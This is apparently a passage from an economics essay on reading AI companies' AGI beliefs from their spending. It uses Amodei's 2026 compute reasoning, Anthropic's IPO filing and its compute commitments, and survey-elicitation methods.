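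Manski's other example is a game in which one player offers another a share of a sum, say $100. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Many people offer $50, which experimenters have taken as a sign of fairness. But a selfish player would also offer $50 if she thought the chance of acceptance rose steadily from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for an offer of $100. If she thought the chance started at 50% for a tiny offer and rose steadily to 100% at $50, she would offer only $25, while a fair-minded player with the same expectations would still offer $50. Asking players what they expect can therefore reveal which of them are selfish, but not if both kinds think the chance rises steadily from zero to 100% at $50, because then both offer $50.

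In the running example, suppose a company says that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the data centre's working life, but declines to build. The data centre would gain 300 with AGI and lose 40 without it, so at face value the company is turning down an expected profit of 130. If k is again the worth of a dollar with AGI compared with a dollar without it, the refusal makes sense when

300k × 0.5 < 40 × 0.5, so k < 0.133.

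Either the company values a dollar after AGI at less than about 13 cents, or it couldn't get the money or the chips, or it doesn't believe its own statement and puts the probability below 11.8%. If staying out would also cost it 200 with AGI, the first explanation requires it to value that dollar at less than 8 cents. Expensive funding alone is an unlikely explanation, because outside money would have to raise the cost from 100 to over 230.

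If a company instead builds the first data centre and freely turns down the second, its stated probability gives a range for k.

| Stated probability of AGI | Worth of a dollar with AGI that fits both choices |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| 10% | 1.2 to 2.1 |
| 20% | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.015 to 0.026 |

The last row is hard to believe, since the board would have to value a dollar after AGI at about two cents. An analyst who heard that board say 90% would have good reason to suspect it was exaggerating.

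But exaggeration brings back the original problem. If the board multiplies the odds it privately assigns to AGI by an unknown factor, b, whenever it speaks in public, an analyst can infer only k/b from its statement and its two choices. A candid board that thinks AGI has a 50% chance and values a dollar after AGI at 20 cents will say 50% and build one data centre. A board that values all dollars equally, privately thinks the chance is 16.7%, and inflates the odds fivefold will say and do the same. To tell the two boards apart, the analyst needs separate evidence about how candid they are.

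### Do people act on what they tell surveys?

One test of whether people answer surveys candidly is whether they act on their answers. In *Expectations and Investment* (2016), Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer used Duke University's quarterly survey of American finance chiefs. Firms whose finance chiefs expected faster earnings growth planned to invest more, and later did. These expectations helped explain investment even after allowing for Tobin's q and other standard predictors. The finance chiefs made predictable errors because they expected recent earnings trends to continue, but an analyst can still use inaccurate forecasts to learn what they believe.

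Luigi Guiso and Giuseppe Parigi, in *Investment and Demand Uncertainty* (1999), used a survey in which Italian manufacturers gave probabilities for different rates of growth in demand. The less certain a firm was, the less its investment responded to the demand it expected, especially if it could not easily reverse the investment. *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* (2022), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, found a similar pattern in a Census Bureau survey of about 25,000 American manufacturing plants, with investment about 6% lower when uncertainty was two standard deviations higher. Plants with more uncertain managers also relied more on rented equipment and temporary workers, which they could give up if demand fell short. These results differ from Lautenbacher's for German firms during the COVID-19 crisis, when uncertainty did not seem to make managers wait.

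Stefano Giglio and colleagues compared investors' stated beliefs with their actual portfolios in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021). They surveyed clients of the fund manager Vanguard. An investor who expected shares to return one percentage point more over the next year held, on average, only about 0.7 percentage points more of her portfolio in shares. In the standard textbook rule, the share of wealth to hold in stocks is

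(expected return − safe rate)/(γσ²),

where γ is aversion to risk and σ is the volatility of stocks. With γ at 4 and σ at 20%, each extra point of expected return should add 6.25 points to the share. An analyst who used the textbook rule to work back from portfolios would therefore greatly underestimate how much investors disagree. The link was stronger among investors who traded often, paid attention to their accounts or felt confident in their beliefs. A board deciding on a $100 billion data centre surely pays more attention than a typical Vanguard client, but the result is a warning against assuming that spending moves in step with belief.

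In all four studies, respondents predicted ordinary outcomes such as next year's earnings, demand or share returns. They had seen many such outcomes before and would soon find out whether they were right. None of the surveys covered AGI, so the results show that stated expectations can be informative, but not that a chief executive's AGI forecast is informative.

### What Amodei thought it was safe to buy

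Executives rarely explain their AGI forecast and their computing budget in the same conversation. Dario Amodei did in February 2026, when Patel asked him why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if it expected such powerful AI so soon (*Dario Amodei*).

Amodei's milestone was a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work that people do. He put the chance of reaching it within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to three years. He was less sure how soon revenue would follow. He thought trillions of dollars might arrive one or two years after the technology, or possibly as many as five.

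This delay greatly affects what a company should buy. Suppose the technology has a one-in-six chance of arriving in each of the next three years, for a total of 50%, and the revenue follows one, two or three years later, with equal chances. The chance that the revenue arrives within three years is then only 17%.

The delay is another possible explanation for why the company that states 50% declines to build. If AGI arrives in three years and raises the data centre's earnings two years after that, then at the rate of decline used earlier, buying the chips makes sense only if the company is 99.7% sure of the improvement. The company could therefore believe its own forecast, value all dollars equally and have plenty of money, and still be right not to build.

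Amodei refused to buy $1 trillion a year of computing for 2027 because he couldn't be sure Anthropic's growth would continue. Revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, and growing tenfold a year for two more years would bring it to $1 trillion. The computing to match that revenue would cost $5 trillion over five years. The table shows what would happen if growth fell short.

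| Revenue growth | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Shortfall against a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1,000 billion | None |
| Slightly slower | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Even the $200 billion shortfall exceeds the $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments that The Tech Portal reported Anthropic held at the end of September 2026. Amodei therefore planned for a world of "hundreds of billions, not trillions" and accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers.

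A company that could go bankrupt needs more confidence in AGI than one that could absorb the loss. Suppose that losing 40 on the data centre would bankrupt the company and destroy its other business, worth 500. The company then breaks even when 300p = 540(1 − p), or p = 64.3%. If it puts the probability of AGI at 50%, it should not build, while Microsoft, with the same belief and the same data centre, should.

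One of Patel's two objections was that a rival might buy the trillion dollars of computing and pull ahead. Amodei replied that the rival might go bankrupt first. He also suspected that some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet" and did not understand their risks. If he is right, we can infer little about any considered forecast from their spending. But he has an obvious interest in portraying competitors as reckless.

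Patel also objected that Amodei's purchases would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars of revenue were ten years away. Amodei denied holding this view and pointed to the industry as a whole. He estimated that companies were building 10–15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that the figure was tripling every year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to $3–4.5 trillion a year, in line with his forecast. But the calculation extends a trend, so it doesn't show that the companies building the capacity share his view.

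Events since February support his judgement about which mistake was worse. He had said Anthropic bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for another full year of tenfold growth. By the end of October, revenue had reached an annual pace of $81 billion, ahead of the roughly $68 billion that steady tenfold growth would have produced. Anthropic ran short of computing capacity and bought $5 billion of it at short notice in the third quarter, which turned the second quarter's operating profit of $974 million into a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic could easily survive that loss, which was a tiny fraction of the shortfalls in the table.

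### What the prospectus commits Anthropic to

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its initial public offering, on October 26. In a November 10 amendment, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

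That total doesn't show that Amodei changed his mind, because he had ruled out spending $1 trillion a year, and these commitments run until 2045. About half of the money, $451.6 billion, falls due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
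| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic's computing commitments for the busiest period average less than an eighth of what Amodei said would be ruinous. If computing continues to take 55% of revenue, as it did in the first half of 2026, Anthropic needs about $213 billion in yearly revenue to support $117 billion of computing. That is 2.6 times its pace in October and would take growth of about 38% a year for three years. Payments in the peak year will probably be well above the average, and Anthropic may sign more contracts. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* also concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup its commitments. Growing that much would be remarkable, but Anthropic could do it without building a country of geniuses.

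Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Annualized revenue rose from about $10 billion to $46 billion over the same six months, so the commitments were between five and six times yearly revenue at both dates. Anthropic may have increased its commitments just to keep up with customer demand, but an outsider who saw only the commitments might think it had become much more confident about AGI.

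Actual spending is an even less timely guide to belief. Anthropic told investors that it had bought much of its computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. Its $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 therefore largely reflects what it expected between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Comparing that bill with Amodei's February forecast would mean comparing beliefs from different years. New commitments are a better match for current statements.

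Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic devoted at least 66% of its computing power to training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, and at most 27% to serving paying customers. A company putting that much computing power into future models must expect them to be valuable, but the value could come from AGI or just from a product good enough to stop customers moving to OpenAI.

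Anthropic's customers have made few promises in return. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June, contracts for future revenue came to only $10.8 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Since Anthropic bears most of the risk that demand will fall short, its commitments are better evidence that it expects strong demand than they would be if customers had already promised to pay.

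Anthropic may have goals other than profit. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. It might buy extra computing power for safety research, or spend less for safety reasons. An analyst who ignored these goals could wrongly attribute such choices to the company's beliefs about revenue.

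### Which commitments can Anthropic escape?

A promise to spend $100 billion whatever happens is stronger evidence of optimism than a contract of the same size that the buyer can cancel. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) reported that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, then totalling $895.4 billion, were subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, on firmer terms. In an earlier confidential draft, about 80% of the $518 billion in commitments was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

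The table shows the largest contracts, mostly on terms that Tom's Hardware collected. The Google figure is the later one from Infobae.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
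| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, but pays only for delivered capacity |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda doesn't secure its building in time |

According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under arrangements that have no fixed dollar commitment and are not included in the total.

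To see how much the right to cancel matters, suppose a company can reserve the hypothetical data centre for 10 and pay the other 90 only once it knows whether AGI will arrive. It gains 300 if AGI arrives and loses 10 if it doesn't.

| Terms | Break-even probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| Company can cancel after paying 10 | 3.2% |
| Company must pay in full but can absorb a loss | 11.8% |
| Company must pay in full and a loss would destroy its other business, worth 500 | 64.3% |

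A news report might describe all three contracts as a commitment of 100, but that amount implies a probability of at least 3.2% in the first row and at least 64.3% in the last. An analyst therefore also needs the contract terms and the company's finances.

Contracts that Anthropic can cancel are useful as evidence because Anthropic can repeatedly reconsider them. The SpaceXAI capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. From early 2027, each time Anthropic chooses to keep it for another 90 days, it will show that it expects the capacity to be worth the roughly $9.3 billion it will cost over that period. But such a short commitment mainly reveals expected demand over the next few months. SpaceXAI can also cancel, so the contract could end without Anthropic having become less optimistic.

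### Reasons to shade a forecast

Executives can gain a lot from forecasting short timelines, which attract investors, recruits and customers and may deter rivals. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that each of the company's seven founders also planned to sell about $250 million of shares. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens any personal motive to exaggerate but doesn't reduce the company's need for money. Sarma and colleagues warned that spending financed partly by bold claims is not separate evidence for those claims.

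Forecasts can serve political aims too. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI, which is more urgent if powerful AI is close. A company that feared regulation or alarming its customers might prefer to sound less sure that powerful AI is close. So an outsider can't assume that every public forecast is too early.

A prospectus is a more reliable source than a podcast for a company's contracts and revenue, because American investors can sue over false or misleading statements in the prospectus. The legal protection that covers listed companies' forecasts does not extend to an initial public offering. The threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to include warnings, because investors will find it harder to claim that a company misled them about a risk it described. Mint counted 88 risk factors across 93 pages of Anthropic's filing. They include catastrophic risks to humanity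 from AI, but a lawyer would want that warning in the document even if the company thought a catastrophe was very unlikely.

The filing is also a sales document. It cites an estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031 and suggests that the figure is probably too low. The earlier draft said demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", which helps to justify buying so much of it. The blog thezvi argues that the prospectus plays down both the danger of advanced AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, so that the company sounds normal. It also finds that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A plan that guides the company's spending is better evidence of what it expects than a list of everything that might go wrong.

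Even a sincere forecast is hard to use if the stated probability changes or the predicted event is unclear. In the February interview, Amodei first put the ten-year probability at 90% and later at 95% or 99%. The odds are 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%, so the value an analyst infers for a dollar after AGI would differ by a factor of 11 between the two. Patel also wondered whether he and Amodei meant the same thing by "a country of geniuses", since Patel would happily pay $5 trillion to run a real one.

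Outsiders can check whether an executive tends to exaggerate only if the executive's forecasts specify in advance what will be measured. Amodei told Patel that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, as he had predicted. According to the prospectus, Claude wrote 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September, seven months later. Both statements can be true if the measures differ or the share hardly changed.

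### Questions that would work better

A better survey would tie each probability to a specific investment. A researcher could choose a data centre that the board is about to approve and ask for the probability that AI will be able to do most economically valuable work by 2028, 2030 and 2035. She would then ask what the data centre would earn in each case, and how much more the company could borrow or buy from suppliers. Directors should answer separately, since a board may have no shared belief. Manski suggested letting people give ranges when they can't settle on one probability. This would also help with AGI, since survey respondents often say 50% when they have little idea.

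The most useful question to ask a company might be how much it would spend if it knew that AGI would not arrive before 2040. If a company that plans to spend $200 billion answers $170 billion, only $30 billion of its spending depends on the possibility of earlier AGI. An analyst who inferred the company's beliefs about AGI from the full $200 billion would be badly wrong. Similar questions could test the other explanations, such as how much the company would spend if rivals halved their spending or suppliers doubled their deliveries.

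Directors may not know exactly what they would do in such cases. Blass, Lach and Manski (2008), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, used households' stated probabilities of making each choice to estimate their preferences for a reliable electricity supply. A director could likewise give an 80% chance that the company would approve the data centre if AGI were ruled out until 2040, and a 95% chance if AGI were certain by 2030. A small gap between these chances would mean that AGI matters little to the decision, however likely the director thinks AGI is.

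Keeping executives' forecasts confidential would reduce their incentive to impress investors. A central bank or statistical agency could collect the forecasts, as it does other business surveys, and later compare them with what each company built. Averages of only five well-known companies would not hide individual answers well, so the agency might have to wait several years before releasing anything. Executives might still exaggerate if they thought their answers could influence policy.

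Paying directors for accurate forecasts would not solve this, because the payment would be worth more or less to them after AGI. A common scheme deducts the square of the forecast's error from a fixed reward. Under it, a director who values all dollars equally does best by stating her true probability. But a director who thinks AGI has a 20% chance, and who values a dollar after AGI a third as much as a dollar without it, does best by saying 7.7%. The researcher could instead reward forecasts of nearer events that are unlikely to change what a dollar is worth, such as next year's computing prices or whether an AI system passes a particular test. A director's record on those questions would give some idea of how far to trust her answer about AGI.
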